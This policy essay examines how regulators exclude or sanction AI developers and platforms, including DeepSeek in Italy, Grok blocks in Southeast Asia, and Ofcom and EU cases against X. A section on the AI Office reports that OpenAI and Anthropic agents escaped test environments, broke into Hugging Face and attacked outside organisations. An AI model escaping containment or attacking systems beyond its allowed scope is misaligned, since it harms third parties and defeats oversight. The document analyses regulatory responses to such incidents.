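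Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, got further with DeepSeek than the Garante did by asking for less. It had accused DeepSeek of failing to warn users that its answers could be false, and closed the case in January 2026 in return for binding commitments, according to Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026). DeepSeek had 120 days to report its progress and risked a fine of up to €10 million if it failed, as The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026) reports. DeepSeek may have agreed because the Garante's earlier order persuaded it to take Italian regulators seriously, or because the changes were easy to make. Fang Liang of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, told the newspaper that DeepSeek could easily change its interface and terms but would find it harder to guarantee technical improvements.

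Malaysia blocked Grok eight days after its first notice. Its communications regulator wrote to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January 2026, demanding technical safeguards against sexual images made with Grok. In its replies, X relied mainly on users to report the images afterwards, according to Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026). Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reports that the regulator lifted the block after X confirmed at a meeting that it had added the safeguards. Indonesia, which had also blocked Grok, accepted a written promise from X of stronger safeguards, limits on some features and a procedure for incidents. Its ministry said it would check each measure and might block Grok again, the news agency ANTARA reported.

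X was also under pressure from others besides the two governments. *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) notes that xAI had already limited the image tools to paying users. X made further changes in mid-January, within days of Ofcom opening its investigation. The EU opened its own case on 26 January, as described in the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). X might have made the same changes without the blocks, though perhaps not as quickly.

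The Philippines also announced a ban, on 15 January. Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, explains that it, Indonesia and Malaysia could move so fast because they had blocked sites before, over matters such as pornography and gambling, and so had the legal powers and technical means ready.

Ofcom was much more hesitant about X. In late January its officials said the bar for a blocking order was high, because they wanted any order to survive a challenge in court (MLex). A week later Ofcom said it was unlikely to seek such orders routinely. It also said it could not investigate illegal images made with the standalone Grok service, because British law does not cover most of what a chatbot creates for a single user. Ofcom was probably right to be candid about the limits of its powers, but its statements also gave X good reason to think a British block unlikely.

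### What customers would lose

Italy restricted ChatGPT four months after its launch, when few people depended on it. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared changes in activity in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain over the same days. Experienced Italian programmers produced about as much as before, apart from a small drop in routine tasks. Less experienced ones were about 10% more likely to record some work in the first two working days after the restriction. An earlier version, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, had found that software releases by one group of programmers roughly halved for two days, but it was replaced by the later version, which used more data and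 other measures of output.

Those results are weak evidence about the effects of an exclusion now. ChatGPT was much less capable then, other AI coding tools remained available, and few organisations had built their work around it. Suppose a hospital group has 1,000 doctors, and a model that drafts their letters saves each of them half an hour a day. If the model suddenly became unavailable, the group would lose 500 hours of doctors' time a day until it found a replacement. Tax offices and police forces may rely on the same model, so ministers could hear complaints from their own departments. Justice Luiz Fux, who voted to uphold Brazil's suspension of X, warned that it should not indiscriminately affect people and companies outside the case.

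Dependence on a model usually grows with time, so a regulator can exclude it with less disruption soon after its launch. The Garante acted against DeepSeek within days of the release of the model that made the company famous. If it had waited two years, the same order might have disrupted thousands of companies.

Excluding a developer hurts its customers less if they can switch to another model. By late 2026 several developers offered models of similar ability, and the best downloadable models were only months behind. Few hospitals would notice that difference in a discharge letter drafted by a model. Most of the burden would come from switching, since the hospital would have to test the new model, connect it to its records and sign a new contract.

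If the danger is not immediate, a notice period lets customers do this while the old model still works. In the large market above, suppose €350 million of the €400 million loss to users comes from sudden disruption, and three months' notice reduces this part to €50 million. Full exclusion would then cost €100 million in losses to users and €100 million in retaliation. It would last only nine months of the first year, so it would prevent €225 million of harm instead of €300 million. That still exceeds the €200 million cost, so the regulator would now act.

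Notice also gives the developer time to comply before anyone loses access. Notice achieves little if every other leading developer refuses the same duty, because customers would have no lawful substitute. Governments could prepare for a dispute by requiring hospitals and public bodies to keep a second supplier's model tested and ready.

Limits on new sales protect existing customers even better. Companies that already use the model can keep it, while the developer loses new customers to its rivals. The pressure also increases over time, because a developer that cannot release new models in a country will soon be selling an outdated one there. But existing customers would still be using a model that the regulator considers unsafe, so this approach suits a dispute over missing documents better than a proven danger.

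### Workarounds and downloaded weights

Kreitmeir and Raschky found some evidence that Italians used virtual private networks (VPNs) and other tools to reach ChatGPT during the restriction. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the Italian case, points out that this makes the measured effects of the ban too small, because some people counted as cut off still had access. Nigerians got around their government's ban on Twitter soon after it began in June 2021, and the ban ended in January 2022 with an agreement between the company and the government (*How Language, Culture, and Geography shape Online Dialogue* (2024)).

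To prevent this, Brazil's Supreme Court threatened to fine anyone who used a VPN to reach X 50,000 reais (about $8,900) a day. Many users went elsewhere. According to Brazil Reports' *With X blocked, Brazilians flock to other platforms like Bluesky*, Bluesky, a smaller rival, gained 2.6 million users within days, 85% of them Brazilian, and Brazilians searched Google for it more often than for VPNs. But Meyer (2024), in *Millions of new users flock to Bluesky*, put the first 2 million sign-ups at only about a tenth of X's Brazilian users. The threatened fines were also harsh on ordinary people who had only opened an app.

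VPNs reduce the protection that exclusion gives the public more than the pressure it puts on the developer. A student can easily reach a blocked chatbot through a VPN, but a bank can't run its customer service that way, because it needs a contract, an invoice and a lawful supplier. The developer therefore loses most of its income from business customers even if many individuals still get in. Those individuals may include the people the regulator most wants to stop, since a criminal has more reason than a bank to get around the block.

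Published weights are a bigger problem, since no order can recall the copies. An Italian who had downloaded one of DeepSeek's models before the Garante's order could go on running it. Exclusion then prevents little harm and takes little from the developer, which earns nothing from those copies. Exclusion may still affect the developer's paid services and its decision whether to publish the next model.

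### Developers that threaten to leave first

A developer can respond to a threat of exclusion by threatening to leave. Meta went further in Canada over the Online News Act, a law meant to make large platforms pay news publishers. In August 2023 it stopped showing news to Canadians on Facebook and Instagram. *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025) found that within four months, nearly half of local news outlets had stopped posting on those platforms entirely. Some users posted screenshots of articles instead. There were fewer screenshots than there had been links, but they drew about as much engagement. The withdrawal hurt the publishers the law was supposed to help, while Meta kept its Canadian users and advertisers and gave up only one kind of content.

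A developer's threat to leave has to be credible too. Leaving makes sense only if complying costs more than the market is worth. It would make no sense for the developer in the example to give up €600 million a year in the large market to avoid spending €60 million, so the regulator can treat that threat as a bluff. The threat is believable in the small market, where the developer earns €30 million. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then still a draft. Within days he said OpenAI had no plans to leave.

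Developers can more plausibly threaten to withhold one product than to leave the market. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold its new multimodal models, which handled images as well as text, from the EU because it found European regulation unpredictable. This cost Meta much less than leaving would have. If a developer withholds a model it has not tested properly, it is doing what a partial exclusion would have required. The threat should worry the regulator more when the model is safe and the developer is withholding it only to make voters angry about the law.

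### Countries acting together

Small countries can act together to increase what a developer stands to lose. In the example, each small country would be willing to impose only partial exclusion, which would cost the developer €7.5 million a year. If nine of them did so, the developer would lose €67.5 million, just over the €60 million cost of complying. The developer's government would also find it harder to retaliate against nine countries than against one.

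Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue in *Global AI Governance* that only a handful of governments can enforce their rules on companies abroad. They advise the rest to form coalitions and influence developers through international technical standards. Most standards bodies give each national member one vote, so a small country has more influence there than it would by passing a law that foreign companies can ignore. But standards take years to agree, and a developer that refuses to obey the law may not follow a standard either. Hacker and colleagues also note that every country can regulate the local companies that build models into their products, which gives it some influence without the developer's cooperation.

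Trajano wants the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to agree on common rules for AI-made sexual images, and warns that separate national bans could push harmful content to wherever the rules are weakest. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines acted against Grok within five days of each other, which suggests that governments can respond together quickly when a danger is obvious. They would find it harder to agree on a hidden danger, such as a model's ability to help make a weapon.

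Countries can also free-ride on any coalition. A country that stays out keeps access to the model, and if the others succeed, it also gets the safer version. The developer can encourage this by offering wavering countries lower prices or a new data centre.

The EU avoids much of the problem because the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models for all 27 member states. But pooling powers can also stop the country most willing to act. Italy acted alone to restrict ChatGPT in 2023, when OpenAI had no recognised base in the EU. Now that the Irish data protection regulator leads on OpenAI, Italy could act alone only in exceptional circumstances, such as an urgent threat to people's rights.

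### What exclusion cannot stop

A developer that has lost a market can keep training models elsewhere. The developer in the example would keep €8 billion of its €10 billion in sales after losing the large market, and could spend the money on a more capable successor. It could also keep using the banned model internally, to write code or help design the next one. Normally only the developer's home government, or a country that hosts its data centres, can make it stop training.

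Exclusion may also leave the regulator knowing less. A developer that left the EU entirely would have little reason, and probably no duty under the AI Act, to tell the AI Office what its next model could do.

This matters most for the gravest dangers. Suppose officials see a 5% chance that a model will help someone cause €20 billion of damage in the large market. The expected harm is €1 billion, twice the €500 million that full exclusion would cost in losses to users and retaliation. But if nine-tenths of the danger comes from people abroad, who could still use the model after the ban, exclusion would remove only €100 million of it directly. To be worth its cost, it would need a good chance of making the developer fix the model everywhere. If y is that chance, the regulator should act when

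€100 million + y × €900 million > €500 million

so y has to be above about 44%. A large market could plausibly reach that figure, because a developer losing €600 million a year there would have good reason to spend €60 million on getting back in. If a small country excluded the same developer, it would lose only €30 million a year and would probably go on selling the unsafe model everywhere else.

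## Whether enforcement can keep pace with AI development

A developer that believes a sanction is coming may still ignore it if it expects to replace the model first. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November, roughly one every three months. Investigations are much slower. In April 2024, the European Commission opened a case that covers scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and it reached preliminary findings on 3 December 2026 (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). At Anthropic's 2025 pace, a developer could release about ten new models in those 31 months.

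How much a delay in enforcement matters depends on what the developer did wrong. An order to withdraw a model achieves little once customers have moved to its successor. An order to change how a company tests its models would also apply to every later model, so it could be useful even after two years, though the company would have kept testing the old way until then.

Regulators began three cases in 2026 that test how quickly they can act. Two concern the sexualised images made with Grok, and the third concerns AI agents that escaped from their developers' tests.

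### Ofcom's investigation of X

Ofcom started quickly, opening its formal investigation into X on 12 January 2026, a week after first contacting the company. Roch Valley Radio reported that Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, called it "vital that Ofcom complete this investigation swiftly". Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information the following week, but on 3 February it warned that such investigations typically take months.

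By then Ofcom had found that the Online Safety Act did not cover part of the problem. People could use Grok through its account on X or through a standalone service run by xAI. Ofcom explained that the Act does not apply to a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. Even when the Act applies to a chatbot, it generally covers an image made without an internet search only if the image is pornographic or other users can see it.

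Ofcom could therefore investigate X for letting illegal images spread, but not xAI for letting people create them on the standalone Grok service. On xAI, it could only consider whether the company needed age checks for pornography.

In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok with Ofcom's own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom found that some accounts could see pornography behind X's age gate without proving the user's age, though only in specific conditions that had little to do with the reports about Grok. X fixed the fault at once. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, setting aside the child-safety part without deciding whether X had broken the law.

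In *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), Ofcom promised another update by the end of the year, but none had appeared by 2 December. Eleven months after its first letter, Ofcom had not reached a provisional view on whether X broke the law. X had announced its main change to Grok within ten days of that letter, so the pressure of an investigation took effect long before any ruling.

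### The Commission's investigation of X

In early January 2026 the Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. The order was modest but useful, because a company can quickly delete evidence that a regulator will need a year later.

The formal case began on 26 January. The Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, and whether it first sent the Commission a special risk report, which the DSA requires before a platform adds a feature that could greatly change its risks (European Commission). On the same day, the Commission extended a case begun in December 2023 to cover X's switch to a Grok-based system for recommending posts (PPC Land). The Grok case was still open in early December. If it continues into 2027, the Commission will have to extend the document preservation order.

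In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) argues that the Grok case tests whether the Commission can enforce the DSA at all. She cites an estimate that users made and spread at least 23,000 sexual images of children. Nobody disputes that such images are illegal. If the Commission cannot secure real consequences here, she reasons, it has little hope of doing so for disinformation or addictive design, where people disagree about what counts as harm.

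Vergnolle also studied the three annual risk reports that X produced under the DSA. None mentioned Grok as a risk, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". From the legal and technical links between X and xAI, which offers Grok, she concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it in either case. She wants the Commission to rule that platforms cannot leave integrated services out of their risk assessments as they please.

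She is right about what is at stake, but the case is harder to prove than its subject suggests. The Commission has to show that X's assessment and safeguards were inadequate and that X's duties extended to Grok, since the DSA does not make a platform liable merely because illegal images appeared on it. The Commission's first DSA case against X, which ended in the €120 million fine, took two years even though the issues were simpler. An AI developer could copy X's tactic by writing a safety report that omits its most dangerous product, so a clear ruling on which products the duties cover would be useful beyond this case.

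The EU's ban on AI tools that make fake nudes took effect at the start of December. The ban should make the next case simpler because the AI Office can apply it to a chatbot without first deciding whether the chatbot is part of a social network. Vergnolle doubts that new bans are the answer when regulators have not vigorously enforced the rules they already have.

### The AI Office's first cases

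The AI Office received its powers on 2 August 2026, days after the first reported case of an AI agent carrying out an unexpected cyberattack, as Tech Policy Press noted. OpenAI had disclosed that agents in a test had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

By early September the Commission had sent its first requests for information under the Act. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the requests went to selected developers and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said some developers did not receive one because her officials had already been in close dialogue with them. In October she said the Commission had also used the requests to ask whether developers ran their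 models in environments the models could not break out of.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both voluntarily given documents to the AI Office. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control (European Commission). Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies.

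On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could begin that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the Commission wanted more detail about the attacks, including whether they had hit organisations in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests so far and was assessing the replies.

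On these facts, neither company is resisting its safety obligations in the EU. Both disclosed the incidents and answered the formal requests. They handed over too little voluntarily, which was not defiance but gave the AI Office a reason to escalate by one step, as it did.

The table compares the three matters with the Meta case. The last column shows how many models a developer would release in the same time if it released one every three months.

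| Matter | Start | Position in early December 2026 | Time so far | New models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom: X and Grok | First contact, 5 January 2026 | No provisional decision | 11 months | 3 |
| Commission: X and Grok | Formal opening, 26 January 2026 | Still open | 10 months | 3 |
| AI Office: OpenAI and Anthropic | First disclosure, July 2026 | Assessing replies, no formal case | Over 4 months | 1 |
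| Commission: Meta and scam advertisements | Formal opening, April 2024 | Preliminary findings | 31 months | 10 |

The AI Office took longer than Ofcom to start, but it had a harder task. Anyone could see the Grok images on X, whereas officials need the developer's own records of a private test to understand how an agent escaped.

### Whether the AI Act covers tests inside a laboratory

The companies may have a good defence. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Both incidents happened during tests, and lawyers quoted in October argued that the Act therefore does not cover them. Legislators sensibly did not want researchers to have to meet a product's legal requirements before they had a product. Developers also have to test for dangerous abilities, and a law that punished them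 for what they found might lead them to test less.

However, people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this reading some support, because it requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. If everything before release were exempt, the word "development" would have little effect. Loss of control is also one of the systemic risks that the Commission named when enforcement began (Fortune (2026)), and a model can escape before its developer releases it.

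The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that the agents' attacks on real organisations amounted to such testing. This is probably its weakest argument, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and a developer can reply that it did not intend the agents to escape.

Whether the exemption for testing before release applies may depend on which models were running. If a developer was testing a model that it already sold, the exemption does not apply. If the model was unreleased, the developer has a stronger case, although the Commission could still ask whether the same faulty test environment was part of its risk management for models on sale. The AI Office should find out early which version each agent used and when that version went on sale. It needs those facts to decide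 whether the exemption applies, so a developer can't reasonably cite the exemption to withhold them.

OpenAI could also object that the attack on Hugging Face took place in July, when its duties applied but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking them. The Commission could avoid this objection by showing that the same weaknesses continued after 2 August, when its power to impose fines began.

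If the companies win, the exemption for research will leave a gap, because an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers does the same damage whether or not its developer has begun selling it. Laws against hacking would still apply, but they usually require intent and are enforced after the damage is done. Legislators could close the gap by keeping the exemption while requiring developers to contain any model that can carry out cyberattacks.

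### Disputes over who is covered

Arguments about scope have slowed all three matters, and regulators sometimes lose them. In May 2025 X sued Australia's eSafety Commissioner over a safety standard for "relevant electronic services", a category that typically includes messaging, email and gaming. The Commissioner argued that X belonged in this category because its users can message each other. In August 2026 Justice Elizabeth Raper of the Federal Court ruled that the standard did not apply to X. Information Age reports that she held that the Australian law rests on "siloed characterisations" of online services, so X could not be both a social media service and a relevant electronic service.

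X had to obey a different code all along, which the industry helped to write and which platforms regard as less burdensome in some ways. The judge objected that the Commissioner's reading would let her bypass the process of developing codes with the industry. The standard remains valid for other companies.

The lawsuit took 15 months, and X had threatened it five months before filing. X was right about the law, though a regulator might describe its conduct as obstruction. If the Commissioner had fined X under the standard, the court would presumably have had to cancel the fine. Regulators who suspect that a developer has a serious argument about scope should ask a court to settle it at the start, while they keep collecting evidence under undisputed powers.

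These disputes arise over chatbots because the same product may search the web, write private messages and publish pictures, and lawmakers wrote separate rules for each. The AI Act avoids part of the problem by regulating the model regardless of its use, but there is now a similar argument over the line between research and release.

### Rights of defence

Companies under investigation have a right to see the evidence and reply. This right explains less of the delay than it seems to, though regulators often mention it when asked why a case is slow. Ofcom said in February that a fair process makes sure its decisions "stick". In the Commission's investigation of Meta and Ofcom's investigation of X, almost all the time so far has gone on gathering evidence and deciding what to do with it. Meta gained the right to inspect the Commission's file only in December 2026, after 31 months, and X has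 not yet received provisional findings to answer.

The Commission's procedural rules for AI models require a developer to make its written observations "succinctly" and within length limits, and allow the Commission to ignore anything that arrives after the deadline (European Commission). The developer's outside lawyers have one week after seeing the file to ask for more of it to be shared with their client. The rules also address one common way of stalling by letting the Commission assume that nothing in a company's documents is confidential if the company doesn't say which parts are when asked (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026).

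Rights of defence indirectly slow the earlier stages, because officials check every claim more carefully when they know that opposing lawyers will read the whole file and that judges may later review it. This delay is a reason to hire more investigators rather than weaken the right of reply.

### Fights over information

Gathering evidence takes most of the time in enforcement, so a company can delay it most by contesting requests for evidence. Meta, X and TikTok lost a dispute in London over Ofcom's data demands (Law360). That should shorten later disputes, because companies now know they need evidence to support a complaint about workload.

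A company can benefit from a legal challenge it loses if the regulator waits for the result. X's dispute over an Australian notice delayed its A$650,000 penalty for years, although X had supplied the missing answers early on. A developer that withheld safety test results until the last appeal could release several models before anyone outside the company saw them. Courts can prevent this by requiring the company to answer while the challenge continues. If the regulator then loses, the court can order it to destroy the material. Officials will still remember what they read, so this works better for test results than for trade secrets.

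### Too few experts

According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, the AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds. If 40 safety staff were split evenly among five leading developers, there would be eight officials for each company, including those who write guidance, read safety reports and answer questions from politicians. A single investigation of an escaped agent could occupy several of them for months.

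Eight people is still more than some developers employ on the same problem. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team, which was supposed to prevent major harms, had two or three members for most of 2025.

More help is coming, but slowly. In July, a month before enforcement began, Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that the EU would pay for extra capacity to evaluate models, especially in cybersecurity, and that she hoped to have it working by 2027.

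Outside experts could fill the gap sooner. The Commission can appoint members of its scientific panel directly, or keep a standing list of experts to avoid running a new selection for every case. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This safeguard is sensible, but it makes leading evaluators harder to appoint in late 2026, because METR, Apollo Research and others have just agreed to work inside Anthropic or OpenAI. The rule does not bar them outright, but the Commission would have to explain why it trusted them to judge a company that gives them access.

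### Interim measures

A regulator that can't finish a case quickly may be able to stop the harm first. The best example under the DSA is TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people in France and Spain for watching videos. On 22 April 2024 the Commission opened a case and said it intended to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later, so the Commission never had to issue an interim order. On 5 August TikTok made a binding commitment not to bring the rewards back, which ended the case after 105 days. However, TikTok gave up only one new feature in two countries, and an AI developer would fight harder for its leading model.

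Interim orders can also go wrong. In a 2001 competition case, the Commission issued one that ordered IMS Health, which sold data on medicine sales, to share its method of organising the data with rivals. An EU judge suspended the order within months, and the Commission later withdrew it. The Commission did not impose another in a competition case until 2019.

The danger of a mistake grows with the length of the order. Suppose an unsafe model would do €50 million of harm a month, and keeping it off the market costs its users and developer €20 million a month. An interim order does more good than harm on average if the chance that the model is unsafe is above

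€20 million ÷ €50 million = 40%

This threshold is the same however long the order lasts. But if the model turns out to be safe, an order that runs through a two-year investigation wastes €480 million, compared with about €40 million if a judge lifts it after 60 days. Quick court review therefore makes it reasonable to give regulators a power they will sometimes misuse.

The Commission's own regulation allows interim measures on AI models "before opening proceedings". Read literally, the power ends when the formal case begins, which is often when officials first have solid evidence. If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, it may lose its fastest remedy over those incidents. It could still require restrictions under Article 93, and a court might read the phrase as permitting early action without barring later action. The Commission would do better to amend the regulation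 before a developer raises the point.

Under British law, Ofcom must apply to a court for an interim order, and it has asked Parliament to make these orders easier to obtain. In the Grok case, an application would probably have failed anyway because of X's early changes. Ofcom would have had to show a continuing risk too serious to wait for proof.

### Fixed deadlines

Short deadlines work well for simple questions. X met the four-day deadline Ofcom set in January for explaining the Grok images. A developer should likewise be able to say within days which model escaped from a test and whether it is still running.

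Deadlines for the regulator are harder to design. When companies want to merge, EU law gives the Commission 25 working days for a first review and usually 90 more for a full one, and the clock can stop if the companies withhold information. This works because the companies can't merge until the Commission has finished. But a developer under investigation can keep selling its model, so stopping the clock would reward it for withholding documents.

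A better rule would require the regulator to publish a provisional view within, say, six months, and let it draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses to answer its questions. If a developer would not hand over its tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons, the regulator could provisionally assume that the results were bad. A hurried case is more likely to fail in court. Officials might also occasionally wrongly find against a company that had merely lost its files, but the company could correct that error at any time by producing the evidence.

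### Investigating in parallel

When one regulator lacks power over part of a problem, another may have it. On 3 February, the day Ofcom set out the limits of its powers over Grok, Britain's data protection regulator opened an investigation of X and xAI. It is looking at how the companies developed and deployed Grok, and whether they used personal data lawfully. French authorities were also pursuing a criminal investigation, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*.

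Parallel cases by several regulators protect the public if any one case fails. They also burden the company with overlapping questions, and may produce orders that conflict or punish it twice for the same conduct. Each regulator can be tempted to wait for the others' findings. Regulators can limit these problems by sharing evidence where the law allows and agreeing which of them will decide each point.

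A single regulator can also run separate cases against the same company. In May 2026, while the Grok investigation continued, X promised Ofcom that it would meet targets for handling reports of illegal hate and terror content. It also agreed to block access in Britain to accounts run by banned terrorist organisations, and to send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year (Ofcom (2026)). Ofcom confirmed that these promises were separate from the Grok case (Figueiredo (2026)). If Ofcom had combined the two, X could have used its cooperation on terrorism to bargain over Grok.

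### Narrower cases

Ofcom's decision in October to drop the child-safety questions should let it finish sooner. The Commission similarly settled one part of its case against TikTok while its other investigations of the company continued. It reached preliminary findings about TikTok's record of advertisements in May 2025 and accepted binding commitments in December, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. TikTok had up to 12 months to make some of the changes, so even this fairly quick settlement could take a year and a half from findings to results.

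Narrowing a case can weaken deterrence. Ofcom pointed out a fault in X's age gate, X repaired it, and Ofcom made no finding. That was reasonable for a limited fault, but a developer that expected the same treatment could leave its safeguards weak until an inspector noticed. Ofcom kept the right to return to the subject if new information appears. The Commission can similarly reopen a closed case about an AI model if the developer breaks its commitments or gave misleading information, or if the risks from the model change significantly.

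If a developer did resist, the AI Office's narrowest useful case would be over a failure to answer a request for information. Officials would need to prove only that they requested information they were entitled to and did not receive it. A small team could do that in months, while the dispute over the research exemption continued separately. A fine would not establish whether the developer's tests were safe, so the office would have to keep a second team working on that question.

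## What happens when a dispute becomes personal

A long investigation gives both sides time to start arguing in public. The official in charge comments on the case, the company's owner replies in posts to millions of followers, and politicians take sides. Journalists focus on the two people because they are easier to write about than a statute. The dispute becomes personal once either side or the public sees it as a contest between the official and the owner.

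A feud makes it more expensive to give in. The developer in the earlier example would lose €150 million from partial exclusion and could comply for €60 million, so it complies if it sees more than a 40% chance of exclusion. Suppose its owner has publicly promised never to yield, and breaking the promise would cost another €30 million in lost investors, staff and customers. The chance now has to be above

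(€60 million + €30 million) ÷ €150 million = 60%

A regulatory official who has promised to beat a company may also keep pursuing a weak case because dropping it would look like a defeat.

### The Wakeley stabbing video

On 15 April 2024, an attacker repeatedly stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a sermon at a church in Wakeley, a suburb of Sydney. An 11-second video of the attack spread online, and staff of Australia's eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, contacted the large platforms about it. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), some platforms took the video down, but X did not. On 16 April, an official acting for Inman Grant sent X a removal notice listing 65 posts. X had 24 hours to take "all reasonable steps" to remove them, and risked a penalty of up to A$782,500 if it didn't comply.

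X agreed to block the posts for anyone with an Australian IP address. Inman Grant thought this was not enough, because Australians using a VPN could still see them, and asked the court to make X hide the posts from every user in the world. Justice Geoffrey Kennett granted a temporary order on 22 April, at a hearing where X's barrister had only just received the papers, and later extended it to 10 May. In its submissions for the next hearing, the eSafety Commissioner (2024) complained that X was still disobeying the order.

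By then the argument had moved beyond the court. Musk called Inman Grant a "censorship commissar". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called Musk an "arrogant billionaire who thinks he's above the law" (SBS, *Elon Musk's X will no longer be forced to remove videos*). Researchers at Columbia University counted nearly 74,000 posts on X that mentioned Inman Grant before the proceedings, most of them negative, hateful or threatening. Inman Grant said Musk had sent a "dog whistle" to 181 million users, and that people then threatened to kill her and published personal information about her family, including her three children (Blake and Costorphan, *Tech bully Elon Musk’s big win*).

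Her staff were at risk too. On 10 May Kennett banned the publication of their names for two years, or until he ordered otherwise, after seeing evidence that publication could endanger them.

On 13 May Kennett refused to extend the order against X. He agreed with Inman Grant that the law protects everyone physically in Australia, including people using VPNs. He also thought X could reasonably have chosen to delete the posts, as other platforms had. But the Act required only steps that an official could reasonably demand of X, and he did not believe Parliament had meant to let an Australian official decide what people in other countries could see. Experts for both sides agreed that an American court would not enforce such an order, and the video was available on other sites anyway.

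Inman Grant dropped the case on 5 June. She said she had to be careful with public money and was fighting X in five other cases. X announced that "freedom of speech has prevailed". The law firm HopgoodGanim (2024) wrote that Musk had "emerged victorious", although the party to the case was X Corp.

Inman Grant lost because the judge rejected her reading of the statute, not because of the abuse. Commentators at UTS (2024), a Sydney university, had doubted early on that she needed what looked like a worldwide ban. But the feud probably made the mistake harder to correct. She could have accepted X's block, which kept the posts from most Australians, and asked the court only whether X had to do more about VPNs, but by late April that would have looked like giving in to Musk.

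### Thierry Breton's letter

Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner in charge of enforcing the Digital Services Act, had argued publicly with Musk before writing his letter. On 12 July 2024 the Commission sent X its preliminary findings about checkmarks, advertising records and researchers' access to data. Saleem reported in *Elon Musk Lobs A Bombshell* that Musk responded by accusing the Commission of offering X a "secret deal" to avoid a fine in return for censorship. Breton replied that any platform may offer commitments to settle a case, and that X's staff had asked how to do so.

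Whoever was right, Musk had made an ordinary settlement sound like a bribe, so offering one would have embarrassed X. But by December 2025 two other platforms, AliExpress and TikTok, had avoided sanctions by making commitments, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Fines Musk’s X €120m, Firing Shot in Transatlantic Tech Showdown*.

On 12 August 2024, shortly after riots in Britain, Breton published a letter to Musk, who was due to interview the presidential candidate Donald Trump live on X hours later. Breton reminded Musk that people in the EU could listen to the interview and that X had to limit the spread of harmful content. He added that the effects of any illegal content might be relevant to the Commission's open case against X, and that he would not hesitate to use all the Commission's powers, including interim measures.

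Musk answered with an obscene joke from a film, and Trump's campaign told the EU to mind its own business. The next day the Commission said that Breton had not agreed the timing or wording of the letter with its president, Ursula von der Leyen, or with the other commissioners.

Breton had a legal argument, because the DSA requires platforms to reduce such risks and X was already under investigation for illegal content. But the interview had not happened yet, so he could not identify a breach. By linking a candidate's interview to an open case, he made the Commission appear to threaten a company over political speech, and his colleagues then made it look disorganised too.

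Breton resigned in September 2024, accusing von der Leyen of asking France to replace him for personal reasons. The letter may have weakened his position, but the two had disagreed about other matters for months.

### Measures against officials

On 23 December 2025, the US State Department barred Breton and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the country. Officials used a section of immigration law that lets them exclude people whose entry could seriously harm American foreign policy (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *Department of State imposes visa sanctions on individuals for alleged online censorship*, 2025). Sarah Rogers, the official who named the five, cited Breton's letter to Musk as one of the reasons.

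Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused European "ideologues" of coercing American platforms. Paris and Berlin described the US entry bans on five people as intimidation (Bloomberg Government, *US Sanctions Former EU Official, Others in Swipe at Europe*, 2025), and Breton called his a "witch hunt" (DW). *Trump Bars Global Censorship Agents From Entering US* (Mitchell, 2025) quotes an acknowledgement that the five people's conduct "may have been legal" in their own countries.

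A visa ban on a former commissioner may worry officials who want to visit family in the United States or work there later, even though it does not change any EU decision. The State Department encouraged that fear by saying it could extend the bans to others who "do not reverse course" (TechRepublic's *US Imposes Visa Bans on Five Europeans*).

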